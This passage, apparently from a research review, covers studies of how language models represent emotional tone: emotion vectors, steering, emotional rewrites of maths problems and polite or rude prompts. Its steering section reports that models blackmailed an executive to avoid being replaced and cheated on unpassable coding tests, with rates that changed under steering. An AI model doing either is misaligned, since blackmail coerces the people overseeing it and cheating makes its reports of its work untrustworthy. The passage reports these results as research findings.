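In the additive model of tone and wording, sharing topics across emotions cancels much of the content but leaves any wording that goes with one emotion. The neutral dialogues can't remove this wording either, because it doesn't occur in them. The published samples contain quite a lot of it. In two of the five stories for "nervous", someone wipes their palms on their jeans. In two of the five for "surprised", someone's jaw goes slack, and four of the five for "calm" describe something as "steady" or "even". One "happy" story also breaks the ban on synonyms by describing a laugh as "surprised and delighted".

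Sofroniew and colleagues read ten stories for each of 30 emotions to check their content. They say the vectors probably still contain some confounds from the dataset, and they mention their reliance on synthetic stories as a limitation. The samples suggest that a model asked to show an emotion without naming it may fall back on stereotyped, explicit signs. Vectors computed from such stories could miss quieter ways people express the same emotion.

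The researchers calculated which next tokens each vector makes more likely, and found words that the stories were supposed to avoid. For "sad", the tokens include "grief", "tears" and "lonely", which suggests that the vector represents something close to the concept of sadness. For "desperate", they include "urgent" but also "bankrupt", which names an event that makes people desperate.

### Changing only the dose

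The researchers first tried 12 messages that imply an emotion without naming it, such as a parent's news that their daughter has taken her first steps. The vectors for the intended emotions generally scored high. But some messages contain strong verbal cues, such as "I want to scream" in the anger message.

They therefore wrote templates in which only a quantity changes, such as "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" (Tylenol is a brand of paracetamol). They recorded the scores at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the model's reply. The "afraid" score rises and the "calm" score falls as the dose becomes life-threatening, according to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers.

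*Reproduction Report (Part 1)* (Hong, 2026) adds that the original experiment used six templates, each tested with the vectors for "afraid", "happy", "sad" and "calm". In another template, the "afraid" score rises with the number of hours someone has gone without food. The cosines in the original plots range from about −0.08 to 0.08, so no score can have changed by more than about 0.16.

These values are small. At a cosine of 0.08, about 0.6% (0.08²) of the hidden state's squared length lies along the vector. Values this small may still matter, because adding a vector 0.05 times as long as a typical hidden state greatly changed the model's behaviour in the steering experiments. The comparison is rough, since steering applied that change throughout a task and not at a single token.

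The researchers used a second Tylenol prompt to follow the effect through the model's layers. A cheerful user says they have just taken Tylenol and the pain is gone, then asks for help getting more. The dose is either 1000 or 8000 mg, and nothing else changes. The table compares this test with two others that change a word or two.

| What changes | Early layers | Later layers |
|---|---|---|
| The dose is 1000 or 8000 mg | No clear systematic difference at the digit | "Terrified" scores higher for 8000 mg, most of all at the colon before the reply |
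| A marriage has been "really hard" or "really good", followed by identical sentences about a party | Little difference in the identical sentences | "Happy" scores higher after "good", even in the identical sentences |
| The user is "feeling" or "not feeling" an emotion | Similar scores at the emotion word | The score stays high for "feeling" and falls to nearly zero for "not feeling" |

Adding negation is useful because both versions contain the emotion word. A classifier that only looked for that word would give them the same score, and scores from the early layers are nearly the same. The marriage test is weaker evidence because the model could be carrying the word "good" forward to later tokens.

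### The number is also a cue

The emotion vectors were computed from stories about delayed flights and fences, not from the Tylenol prompts. A word-only classifier trained on the prompts could separate them perfectly, because one contains a 1 and the other an 8, but vectors computed from the stories have no obvious reason to respond to an 8. The result is therefore good evidence that the model combines the number with the words around it.

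It doesn't show that the model has worked out the danger. A rule that larger numbers are more alarming would pass the tests on both doses and hours without food. It would fail on a template where the larger number is better news, such as the months of savings someone has left. A crossed design could test the same rule with two substances:

| | 1000 mg | 8000 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Tylenol | An ordinary dose | A dangerous dose |
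| Sugar | About a quarter of a teaspoon | About two teaspoons |

If $s$ is the score for "afraid", the quantity of interest is:

$$(s_{\text{Tylenol},\,8000} - s_{\text{Tylenol},\,1000}) - (s_{\text{sugar},\,8000} - s_{\text{sugar},\,1000})$$

This would be close to zero if the number alone raised the score. A positive result could still come from a memorised association, since overdose warnings may often mention Tylenol with very large doses. Comparing "sixteen 500 mg tablets" with "two 500 mg tablets" would make that less likely, because the total dose never appears in the prompt.

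Changing the number changes the situation but not the tone, which is the bigger difficulty for research on tone. The user in the second prompt is equally cheerful at both doses. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the higher "terrified" score on the user's words reflects an assessment of the situation rather than the emotion the speaker expresses. Using this vector to find frightened users would therefore risk flagging a cheerful one. A vector that represents danger or urgency, and not fear, might produce the same pattern.

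Number-only pairs are still useful in tone research as a negative control. A probe for the user's tone should give almost the same score at both doses. If it doesn't, it is also responding to how serious the situation is.

### Whose emotion, and at which token

In most of the early tests, the user's emotion was similar to the emotion of a suitable reply, so the scores could have reflected either. The researchers therefore wrote eight messages for which the two should differ. In one, a user complains that the last response was completely unhelpful, and the assistant would normally reply calmly.

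The researchers compared scores at the full stop near the end of the user's message with scores at the colon before the reply and found a correlation of only 0.11. "Loving" scored higher at the colon for all eight messages, including the complaint. The researchers then let the model write 20 tokens of each reply. Scores in the reply correlated at 0.87 with scores at the colon, compared with 0.59 for scores at the full stop. A probe at the colon, where the first Tylenol test measured fear and calm, therefore seems to detect mainly the tone of the coming reply.

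The researchers describe the vectors as "local", meaning that they follow whichever emotion is most relevant to the current or upcoming text, which can change within a sentence. Each of 16 examples described two people with different emotions and then referred to both again. At a word referring to one of them, such as "her", the score for that person's emotion was low in the early layers and rose in later ones, while the score for the other person's emotion stayed low.

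To separate the speakers more systematically, they generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant and randomly assigned an emotion to each. This is a crossed design, so the assistant's emotion should average out when a researcher computes a vector for the human's, and vice versa. They computed four vectors for each emotion:

| | Tokens in the human's turns | Tokens in the assistant's turns |
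|---|---|---|
| Human's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| Assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The two present-speaker vectors were very similar, as were the two other-speaker vectors, but the present-speaker vectors were nearly at right angles to the other-speaker ones. The pattern was the same when "Person 1" and "Person 2" replaced the human and the assistant, so the model seems to distinguish the current speaker from the other participant rather than the user from the assistant. The original story vectors were closer to the present-speaker vectors. A probe trained to detect a user's anger in the user's own words would probably miss it in the hidden states of the assistant's reply, because the same anger lies along a different direction there.

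Other-speaker vectors also seem to include a reaction to the other speaker's emotion. When the researchers added the vector for "the other speaker is angry" to the model's hidden states after the greeting "Hi, Claude", the model apologised. The closest present-speaker vectors were "sorry" (a cosine of 0.36), "guilty" (0.34) and "docile" (0.33). Random assignment should have prevented anger from regularly occurring with apology. But the researchers point out that the model may have written the dialogues more convincingly when the two emotions went together naturally, which would still link them in the data.

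### Emotions that a speaker hides

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a representation of what a speaker feels throughout a conversation, even when the speaker doesn't express it. They trained a linear classifier on dialogues in which characters expressed their emotion, hid it or talked about something else. The classifier chose among 15 emotions, so random guessing would be correct 6.7% of the time.

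| Type of dialogue | Accuracy on held-out examples |
|---|---|
| Emotion expressed naturally | 71.3% |
| Emotion hidden | 76.0% |
| Neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Character writes a story | 76.0% |
| Character discusses other people | 82.6% |

These results may be weaker evidence for such a representation than they appear. When the researchers applied the classifier to a large collection of ordinary documents, the highest-scoring passages had little discernible emotional content. They suspect that the classifier had learned peculiarities of the generated dialogues. Held-out examples from the same set of dialogues couldn't have revealed this.

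A related experiment gave clearer results. The researchers generated dialogues in which a character felt one of the 15 emotions and displayed another, with 100 dialogues for each of the 210 possible pairs. The vectors for hidden negative emotions, which the researchers call "emotion deflection" vectors, had very little in common with the corresponding story vectors. The deflection vectors scored highest on denials, such as "I am not angry" from someone who had good reason to be. When users criticised the assistant, the vector for deflected anger scored high on the assistant's calm reply, while the story vector for anger did not.

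This matters for courteous anger, one of the harder cases for a tone probe. If the model represents hidden anger along a separate direction from open anger, a probe trained only on openly angry text may miss it. However, each dialogue began with a description of the character's situation that could name the emotion, as in "Privately, Cameron is desperate", so the vector may partly reflect that word, carried forward into the later turns. These vectors also scored high on some strongly positive prompts, which the researchers could not explain.

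### Replications in open models

Anthropic published the study itself, and outside researchers cannot inspect Claude's hidden states. Two groups have repeated parts of the study on models with public weights, but neither replication has been peer reviewed.

Hong, of Mass General Hospital and Harvard Medical School, used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the same number of emotions, topics and stories. Hong wrote 12 messages that imply an emotion, and the intended vector scored highest of 12 on nine of them. The report includes the only published repetition of the number test, with Tylenol doses from 500 to 8,000 mg. Across six templates and four vectors, 19 of the 24 scores moved in the expected direction, compared with 12 expected by chance. In 20 of the 24, the correlation with the number had an absolute value above 0.7, so at least one of the five scores that didn't move as expected must have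 had a strong correlation in the wrong direction.

The number test therefore seems to work in a much smaller model too, but the report has errors that call for caution. Its "cosine similarities" range from −1.5 to 2.0, although a cosine must lie between −1 and 1. Hong attributes this to Llama's larger hidden states, but a vector's length doesn't affect its cosine. The values are probably unnormalised projections, which would make their sizes meaningless but should mostly preserve the direction of each trend. Hong also writes that 9 of the 11 criteria passed, but the summary table marks 10 as passed.

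The second replication, *Gemotions*, is a project of DEJAN AI, an Australian search engine optimisation agency. It used a compressed version of Gemma 4 31B and 171,000 stories written by another model. It reports no tests with changed numbers or two speakers, so it provides evidence only about how the vectors relate to one another and their effects in steering.

In Claude, the 171 vectors varied most in valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and the second dimension was roughly arousal, or intensity. The valence dimension also appeared in the Gemma vectors in all 11 layers tested, where it explained 32% to 39% of the variance. Gemma's second dimension separated hostile emotions, such as "vindictive", from tranquil ones, such as "serene", and did not clearly match arousal.

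This is only weak evidence that the vectors capture more than the words. The valence dimension was already present at layer 5 of 60, and Sofroniew and colleagues expect that a simple model of word meanings might produce a similar structure.

In another check, the project applied the vectors to 5,000 texts from a general collection and 5,000 chatbot conversations. "Reflective", "lonely", "desperate" and "grief-stricken" ranked highest in both, in the same order. *Gemotions* counts this as validation, but ordinary chatbot conversations are unlikely to be mainly about loneliness and grief. The raw scores more likely include a constant offset for text that isn't a story. Number-only pairs avoid this problem because both prompts have the same offset, which cancels out when their scores are compared.

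### What steering adds

A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, as Palit and colleagues showed for toxicity. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore added the emotion vectors to Claude's hidden states and measured what changed.

In one experiment, the model chose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector to an activity's description raised the activity's score by an average of 212 points, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by an average of 303.

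Another experiment placed an earlier version of the model in a fictional company, where it received information that it would soon be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. The table shows how often the model used blackmail in one version of this scenario.

| Change to the hidden states (strength 0.05) | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Add "desperate" | 72% |
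| Subtract "desperate" | 0% |
| Add "calm" | 0% |
| Subtract "calm" | 66% |

The researchers also gave the model seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model cheated about 5% of the time when they strongly subtracted the "desperate" vector and about 70% of the time when they strongly added it.

These results show that the directions can affect the model's decisions as well as its vocabulary. In the example where the model cheated with "desperate" added, its text contained no clear signs of emotion, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on writing emotional words. Negative feeling in general also wouldn't explain the results, because adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common.

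Steering cannot show which part of a vector causes the change. If the "desperate" vector combines desperation with time pressure, lost money and stock phrases, steering adds them all together, and a vector for urgency alone might have the same effect. As a partial check, the researchers asked the model "What just happened?" while steering it, and its answers did not include events from the stories. This makes it less likely that the vectors encode specific plots, but it doesn't rule out that they encode something as general as pressure.

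Most of these experiments also concern the assistant's behaviour, not how the model interprets a user's tone. A more relevant test would add the "angry" vector to a user's neutral message and ask the model how the user feels. Whether the model has emotions is a separate, philosophical question. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that the representations change Claude's output without the wider changes in attention, decision speed and motivation that define emotion in biological systems.

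The replications were also weakest on steering. In Llama, steering shifted preferences in the opposite direction to Claude's, and only 3 of 35 vectors had the expected sign. Hong attributes this to positive vectors making Llama reject unsafe activities so strongly that the average fell. Consistent with this, all ten vectors tested in an earlier, smaller version of the experiment without unsafe activities had the expected sign.

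The effects were also tiny, with an average change of −4.6 points for "content", compared with +212 for "blissful" in Claude. Hong attributes this to Llama's weaker preferences, but the range of Llama's scores was only 3.6 times narrower than Claude's. The choice of layer may have contributed, since Hong steered at layer 21 of 32, and Sofroniew and colleagues found that steering strongly affected preferences only in the middle layers.

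In Gemma, the blackmail rate was 86% without steering, 89% with "desperate" added, 82% with "calm" added and 91% with "calm" subtracted. All three changes are in the expected direction, and *Gemotions* concludes that they show a causal influence. But with 100 trials per condition, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as that between 82% and 91% about 6% of the time.

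## The same request rewritten in another tone

Rewriting a request in another tone reverses the Tylenol test by keeping the facts the same and changing the manner. In *TEMPER*, Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026) did this with 900 maths and science problems, which suit the purpose because each has one correct answer and quantities that are easy to check. They rewrote every problem to express anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise, then turned each rewrite back into plain language, producing 5,400 pairs of emotional and neutral texts. They mainly tested whether emotional wording makes models worse at reasoning, but they also compared hidden states.

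### Training a rewriter

Dokme and colleagues first had DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, rewrite 10,000 other maths problems in the six emotions. They used these examples to train a smaller model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, to rewrite a plain problem in a named emotion and to turn an emotional version into a plain one without seeing the original, a step called neutralisation.

Some copies of the rewriter had a second training signal from an emotion classifier that stayed fixed. In one form of this signal, the classifier summarises the emotion of a text in 100 numbers, and training pushes the rewriter's own hidden states towards them:

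$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{100}\|h_s - h_t\|^2$$

The first term measures how badly the rewriter predicts the words of DeepSeek's examples. In the second, $h_t$ is the classifier's 100 numbers, $h_s$ is the rewriter's hidden state after a linear projection to the same size, and $\lambda$ weights the match between them. At $\lambda = 0.02$, an automatic check found every quantity intact in 98.7% of first attempts. At $\lambda = 400$, this fell to 0.2%, and the rewriter turned a problem about chocolate bars into a string of phrases about sighs and empty hearts.

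The benchmark uses five rewriters with weights between 0 and 0.5. The one with a weight of 0 did about as well as the others on the automatic measures, so the emotional style probably comes mostly from DeepSeek's examples. DeepSeek was told to use a given tone, keep the numbers and mathematical words, and leave the problem unsolved. Its instructions did not ban emotion words, unlike those for Keeman's scenes and the Claude stories.

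### One problem in four versions

One problem asks how far Elvis is from home after he drives west for 5 hours and east for 8, at 18 mph throughout. The answer is 54 miles. The table shows how the versions differ and what Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open model, answered.

| Version | Words | What changes | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46 | – | 54 |
| Neutralised | 35 | Shorter sentences with the same facts | 54 |
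| Paraphrase | 57 | Added filler such as "steadily", "exactly" and "a full" | 54 |
| Disgust | 56 | "Ugh", "revolting", "nauseating", a "pathetic" speed, and Elvis has to "slobber his way back east" | 234 |

With the disgust version, the model added up all 13 hours of driving instead of subtracting one leg from the other.

The narrator of this version is contemptuous, so the tone has changed in the ordinary sense. Other rewrites change the situation instead. The fear version of a problem about employees on a guided tour is a story about "souls" whom a company has "trapped" at an abandoned site. The scene is frightening, but the narrator isn't obviously afraid. A probe trained on these texts would therefore have a mixed target, partly the speaker's attitude and partly the emotion of the events.

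### Checking that the quantities survive

Each rewrite had to keep all the original numbers and quantity words, such as "each", "twice" and "half", without revealing the answer. A rewriter had up to three attempts. These checks can't detect every change, since "3 apples per basket" and "3 baskets of apples" contain the same number, so another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, compared the versions. The researchers reviewed every case it flagged. They found altered content in 0.8% to 1.4% of emotional rewrites and 2% to 3% of neutralised ones, and replaced those texts with versions from another rewriter.

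Crowd workers also compared 140 rewrites with their originals, three workers to each. For every rewrite, the majority judged the two versions mathematically equivalent. But they also accepted a rewrite that the model judge correctly rejected, which makes the result less reassuring. In the original, Maddison has five boxes of 50 marbles and receives 20 more, while the rewrite describes each box as "still empty".

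Some published examples that passed keep the original numbers but make the relationship between them ambiguous. In one problem, Emily scores 16 points in the first round of a game and 33 in the second, then loses 48, leaving 1. In the sadness version, she has a "brief surge to 33 points" in the second round. If this means that her total rose to 33, the answer is −15. In the tour problem, each of three groups has seven guides, but the fear version has seven guides watching "from the shadows, assigned to each group", which could mean seven in all.

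### Accuracy under emotional wording

Dokme and colleagues tested eighteen models on the original, emotional and neutralised texts. They also had DeepSeek-V3 paraphrase each problem, adding neutral filler but no emotional or evaluative language. The target length was the average of the problem's six emotional versions. The next table gives average accuracy when the models were not told to reason step by step. GSM8K and MultiArith contain maths word problems, and ARC-Challenge contains multiple-choice science questions. The "frontier" group contains six models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.

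| Models and problems | Original | Emotional | Neutralised | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 open models, GSM8K | 78.6% | 73.5% | 77.4% | 77.3% |
| 12 open models, MultiArith | 86.6% | 83.7% | 87.8% | 86.9% |
| 12 open models, ARC-Challenge | 82.5% | 76.3% | 81.3% | 81.3% |
| 6 frontier models, GSM8K | 96.5% | 94.2% | 95.0% | 96.6% |
| 6 frontier models, MultiArith | 98.6% | 97.5% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
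| 6 frontier models, ARC-Challenge | 96.3% | 94.2% | 95.9% | 96.9% |

Emotional wording lowered the accuracy of every model on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, whether or not the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Dokme and colleagues report a usual loss of 2 to 10 percentage points, though the frontier models lost only about 1 to 2 on average. Disgust caused the largest mean loss, 6.4 points, followed by fear at 5.2. Joy lowered accuracy by only 1.9 points.

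The paraphrases changed scores by a little over one point on average, sometimes up and sometimes down. This is good evidence that rewording alone doesn't explain the loss. Length doesn't explain it either. The paraphrases were meant to match the emotional texts in length, but on MultiArith the emotional versions averaged 1.53 times the original length, while no set of paraphrases averaged more than 1.19 times. Even among texts that had grown by similar proportions, the emotional ones lowered scores by 2 to 5 points, while the paraphrases changed them by at most about 2 points. In one analysis of 1,675 problems that models got right originally and wrong in an emotional version, 17% of the emotional versions were no longer than the original.

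The effect also doesn't depend on one rewriter. Rewriters based on Qwen and Mistral models produced average losses of 3.4 to 4.6 points. Rewrites taken directly from DeepSeek-V3 lowered scores by about 3 points on GSM8K and 2 on MultiArith but did not lower them on ARC-Challenge, perhaps because DeepSeek added little emotion to the multiple-choice questions.

### What neutralisation shows

A neutraliser that is given only the rewrite couldn't restore information the rewrite had destroyed. Dokme and colleagues therefore take the recovery in the table as confirmation that the loss comes from emotional style and not from damaged content. They also report that neutralisation fixed 70% of the problems that models had answered correctly in the original version and incorrectly in the emotional one.

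The 70% figure probably overstates the effect of removing emotion. Some problems are borderline for a model, so any rewording can change whether it answers them correctly. Among problems chosen because the model failed them after one rewording, some will be answered correctly after another, whatever its tone. Average accuracy across all problems avoids this selection effect. On GSM8K, neutralisation still recovered 3.9 of the 5.1 points that the open models had lost.

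Neutralising the emotional versions of GSM8K recovered only 0.8 of the 2.3 points the frontier models had lost, while paraphrasing did not lower their scores. GPT-4o scored 98.0% on the originals, 95.0% on the emotional versions and 95.3% on the neutralised ones. Dokme and colleagues suggest that traces of the emotional version remain in the neutralised text. Those traces might include changes of meaning, which would especially affect a strong model because it makes few other mistakes. But the frontier models recovered most of the loss on MultiArith and ARC-Challenge, so changes of meaning can't be the whole explanation.

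Recovery is also weaker evidence of intact content than the argument requires. The neutralised version of Emily's problem has her scoring 33 points in the second round, and the neutralised tour problem assigns seven guides to each group. In both cases, the neutraliser replaced an ambiguous sentence with its usual reading in a school problem. A model could fail on the emotional version because it was unclear and succeed on the neutralised one because it was clear again, even if emotion had no effect.

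Stronger emotional training increased the loss. On rewrites that passed a fidelity check by two language models, four open models lost an average of 2.8 points at $\lambda = 0.02$ and 17.5 at $\lambda = 70$. But about 39% of the rewrites at the higher weight had failed the check, so those that passed may well have included subtler damage.

### Unusual style or unpleasant content

Models might do badly on emotional maths problems simply because the problems are unusual. To check this, Dokme and colleagues rewrote all 900 problems in three more styles and tested two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The archaic versions use Shakespearean vocabulary, and the bureaucratic ones use legalistic sentences. The third set adds revolting content, such as decay and grime, narrated in a flat voice without emotion words. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so it is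 generally higher for unusual wording.

| Version | Perplexity | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.6 | – |
| Neutral paraphrase | 16.5 | About 0 points |
| Emotional | 23.0 | About 3 points |
| Revolting content, flat narrator | 22.1 | About 3.5 points |
| Archaic | 23.0 | None |
| Bureaucratic | 8.1 | None (a gain of 0.3 points) |

The archaic versions are as hard to predict as the emotional ones but don't hurt performance, so unfamiliar wording is an unlikely cause. The bureaucratic versions help test a related idea, that models struggle with text no real user would write, because a language model rated them the least natural of all.

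The revolting versions reduce performance as much as the emotional ones, although their narrator expresses no attitude, so the loss doesn't require a change of tone. Dokme and colleagues conclude that "affectively loaded content" competes for the model's attention, whether or not the text names an emotion. Another possibility is that any vivid, irrelevant detail distracts a model, and that the archaic and bureaucratic versions are harmless because they add little of it. The small loss for joyful rewrites is some evidence against this, since they are also full of embellishment. Adding pleasant details, such as the smell of fresh bread, in the same flat narration would test it more directly.

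The types of mistake fit either explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sorted the failures of four open models and attributed 30.0% of those on emotional texts to language that had distracted the model from a key number, compared with 13.8% for paraphrases and 4.5% for originals. Dokme and colleagues emphasise that the rate for emotional texts is 6.7 times the rate for originals. The paraphrases are the fairer comparison because they also contain added words, and the rate for emotional texts is about 2.2 times theirs.

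### How far the hidden states move

For the same 900 problems, Dokme and colleagues computed hidden states in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They averaged the final-layer states over all tokens in each text and measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between each rewritten version and its original. They also trained a linear probe to classify each text as an original, an emotional version, a neutralised version or a paraphrase. The table gives averages over the four models, and the emotional distance is also averaged over the six emotions.

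| Version | Distance from the original | Probe's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.722 |
| Emotional | 0.220 | 0.998 |
| Neutralised | 0.069 | 0.807 |
| Paraphrase | 0.036 | 0.888 |

The emotional versions moved about three times as far as the neutralised ones and six times as far as the paraphrases. The fear and disgust versions moved furthest, at about 0.26 each, and lowered accuracy most. The probe identified emotional texts almost perfectly, and most of its errors were between originals and neutralised versions.

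The distances are hard to interpret because the amount of rewording differs between the versions. In the Elvis problem, the paraphrase is the original text with extra words inserted, while the disgust version has new sentences. For each problem and emotion, Dokme and colleagues also chose the acceptable rewrite whose wording differed most from the original, though the candidates were fairly similar. Some of the extra distance could therefore come from heavier rewriting. The archaic and bureaucratic versions would make better comparisons because they also change the wording throughout, but the published distances don't include them.

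### Tone or "revolting"?

The additive model shows what the paraphrase control can establish. Besides the tone shift $t$ and the wording shift $w$, it now needs a shift $r$ that any rewording of a problem produces. Leaving out noise, and assuming that both versions involve the same amount of rewording:

$$h_{\text{emotional}} - h_{\text{original}} = t + w + r$$

$$h_{\text{paraphrase}} - h_{\text{original}} = r$$

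Subtracting the second line from the first removes $r$ but leaves $t + w$, so the paraphrase control can't separate tone from emotional vocabulary. The paraphrase instructions ban emotional language, so the two sets differ in emotional vocabulary by design.

Published examples suggest the vocabulary is also repetitive. In the sadness rewrites, "lonely" describes a day, a purchase and some research on solar energy. The disgust versions of the Elvis problem and of a problem about a classroom both begin with "Ugh" and contain "nauseating" and "crawling". A classifier that only counted words would probably do very well on such texts. Dokme and colleagues report no word-only baseline in their main results or in the appendix of per-model probe scores, so an F1 of 0.998 doesn't show that the hidden states carry any information beyond the words themselves. Averaging the hidden states over all tokens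 makes the problem worse, because each emotional word, such as "revolting", contributes directly to the average.

The paraphrases express no emotion, but in the same table the probe recognised them with an F1 of 0.888, well above its score for the originals. It had presumably learned the features of DeepSeek's filler. If so, it can also learn the features of a model that rewrites text to add emotion.

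The results for anger support the same conclusion. In a check of 20 anger rewrites, most readers recognised anger in only 11 and most often mistook the rest for disgust. Yet a probe for anger alone reached 99.3% accuracy. The readers had seven labels to choose from, while the probe had only two. Still, the probe can't have needed a tone that readers would call anger, and it could have relied on words that the rewriter tends to use when asked for anger.

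Dokme and colleagues also don't say how they split the texts between training and testing. Each problem has fourteen versions, so a careful split would keep all fourteen together, as Choo and colleagues did with queries that shared a scenario.

These gaps would be easy to fill because the benchmark is public. The first step would be to train a TF-IDF classifier on the same four classes. It would be more informative to run the trained probe on the texts that describe revolting things in a flat tone. If the probe labelled them emotional, it would be responding to unpleasant words or images rather than the narrator's attitude. Testing the opposite case, an emotional narrator who uses no emotion words, would require new texts. Sosea and Caragea's rephrasing method is a reasonable model for writing them.

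### Polite and rude prefixes

Studies of politeness usually leave the question unchanged and put a polite or rude sentence before it, which is less likely to alter the content than a full rewrite. Like the tests by Sosea and Caragea, they measure the model's answers, not its hidden states. A model might represent rudeness clearly without answering any worse, or it might lose accuracy because the added sentence is awkward, without representing that sentence as rude.

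The 2025 short paper *Mind Your Tone*, by Dobariya and Kumar, presented each of 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones. The very polite versions began with phrases such as "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and the very rude ones with phrases such as "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" GPT-4o answered 80.8% of the very polite versions correctly and 84.8% of the very rude ones.

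The gap amounts to two questions out of 50. It was statistically significant, but the test compared ten runs on the same questions, so it shows only that the gap recurs on these 50. The neutral versions had no prefix, so they differed from the rest in length as well as tone.

Later work by the same researchers did not reproduce the advantage of rudeness. Their 2026 paper, also called *Mind Your Tone*, repeated the 50-question test and added 570 questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects. Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, then used the same number of MMLU questions with new prefixes of 18 to 25 words each, including a neutral one. They also told the models to reason step by step. All four tests included GPT-4o:

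| Test of GPT-4o | Very polite | Neutral | Very rude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 questions, 2025 | 80.8% | 82.2% | 84.8% |
| 50 questions, repeated in February 2026 | 82.2% | 80.4% | 82.6% |
| 570 questions, neutral version without a prefix | 81.0% | 81.3% | 81.2% |
| 570 questions, prefixes of similar length | 88.5% | 87.8% | 88.2% |

The difference between very polite and very rude is 4 points in the first row and at most 0.4 in the others.

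Other models first seemed much more sensitive. In the 2026 *Mind Your Tone*, a threatening prefix lowered GPT-5-nano's accuracy from 82.4% to 71.2%. With new prefixes and step-by-step reasoning, the same model scored 86.9% under threat and 86.4% with the neutral prefix. Several things changed between the tests, so it isn't clear which change removed the gap, but an effect that disappears with a different threat is hard to attribute to threatening tone in general.

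Prefixes matched for length can also differ in what they request. Kumar and Dobariya found that accuracy varied by 3 points or less across tones, while answer length varied by up to 44%. GPT-4o's answers were shortest after the rude prefix, which tells the model not to "give any extra text", an instruction missing from the flattering prefix. Part of the difference in length could therefore come from the model following that instruction. They checked the prefixes with VADER, which gave scores from 0.95 for flattery to −0.77 for the threat. They acknowledge that this measures the sentiment of the words and doesn't validate politeness.

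*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reported a larger test with prefixes from the first *Mind Your Tone* study, and its results went in the opposite direction. The test used 1,446 questions from six subjects and three models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout). In 36 comparisons with very rude prompts, the neutral or very polite version scored higher 27 times and the very rude version 5 times. Most differences were small. Only 4 of all 54 comparisons by subject were statistically significant, and about 3 would be expected by chance if tone had no effect. The largest was a loss of 3.2 points for Llama on philosophy questions. Cai and colleagues treated questions, not runs, as the sample, which is the better statistical choice because it makes their results better evidence about new questions.

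*No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to English, Hindi and Spanish. Its PLUM corpus contains 1,500 prompts, with 100 per language in each of five categories ranging from friendly politeness to condescension. A language model drafted the prompts and fluent speakers revised them. Annotators agreed well on the categories (a score of 0.83, where 1 is perfect), which is a stronger check on tone than VADER provides. However, the paper does not describe matching the categories for length or vocabulary.

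The researchers collected 22,500 responses from five models and scored each on eight automatic measures, such as readability and coherence. The study's summary reports improvements of up to 11% from polite prompts, but prompt category had no statistically significant effect in English or Hindi. The effect was significant in Spanish, where prompt category accounted for 24.5% of the variation in average scores, and blunt, challenging prompts did better than friendly ones.

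In English, the tone of the earlier conversation mattered more. Scores were significantly higher after a polite history than after an impolite one. This may be partly an artefact, because one of the eight measures is how similar the response is to the user's earlier prompts. A courteous answer could score lower after a rude history because it doesn't resemble those prompts. Mehta and colleagues report that this measure was one of the two that impolite histories lowered most.

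## Style representations that control for the conversation

Rewriting a message in another tone keeps most of its content but adds the rewriter's own habits. Research on writing style uses a different control, leaving the original messages unchanged and restricting which ones a model compares in training. The goal is a style representation, a vector for each text that is close to the vectors of texts in a similar style, regardless of topic.

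Few texts come with style labels, so researchers often train on authorship instead. A model learns to judge whether two posts have the same author, on the assumption that each person writes fairly consistently. Usernames supply the labels, so nobody has to annotate the posts. But people also return to the same subjects, so a model can match a cyclist's posts by recognising that they are about cycling, without learning anything about style.

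In *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022) made topic a less useful shortcut for judging authorship by drawing the different-author examples (negatives) from the same conversation.

### One training triple

They built 210,000 training triples from posts in 100 Reddit communities. Each triple has an anchor post, another post by the same author and a post by someone else:

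| Role | Post |
|---|---|
| Anchor | "don't suggest an open relationship if you're not ready" |
| Same author | "it's clear that these are wildly different situations" |
| Different author, same conversation | "Aren't open relationships about fixing something in the relationship?" |

A network based on RoBERTa computes a vector for each post. Training then minimises:

$$\max\left(0,\; d(a,p) - d(a,n) + m\right)$$

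Here $d$ is the distance between two vectors, $a$ is the anchor, $p$ is the same author's post and $n$ is the other person's. The margin $m$ was 0.5 in the main results. Suppose the anchor starts 0.4 from the other person's post, because both mention open relationships, and 0.6 from the same author's. The loss is 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.7. Training lowers the loss by moving the anchor towards the same author's post and away from the other person's. The loss reaches zero when the other person's post is at least 0.5 further from the anchor than the same author's post is.

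Matching by topic would give the wrong answer in this triple, so the network has to use other cues. The first two posts begin in lower case and have no final punctuation, while the third starts with a capital and ends with a question mark.

If the negative examples had been drawn from anywhere on Reddit, topic would usually have been a good guide to authorship. In the training data, 56% of same-author posts came from the same community as the anchor, compared with 1% of randomly chosen posts by other people.

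### What happens when topic stops helping

To measure the effect, Wegmann and colleagues kept the same anchors and same-author posts and changed only the source of the negatives. The table shows each network's AUROC for separating same-author from different-author pairs, tested on authors who did not appear in training.

| Negatives in training | Test negatives from the same conversation | From the same community | From anywhere |
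|---|---|---|---|
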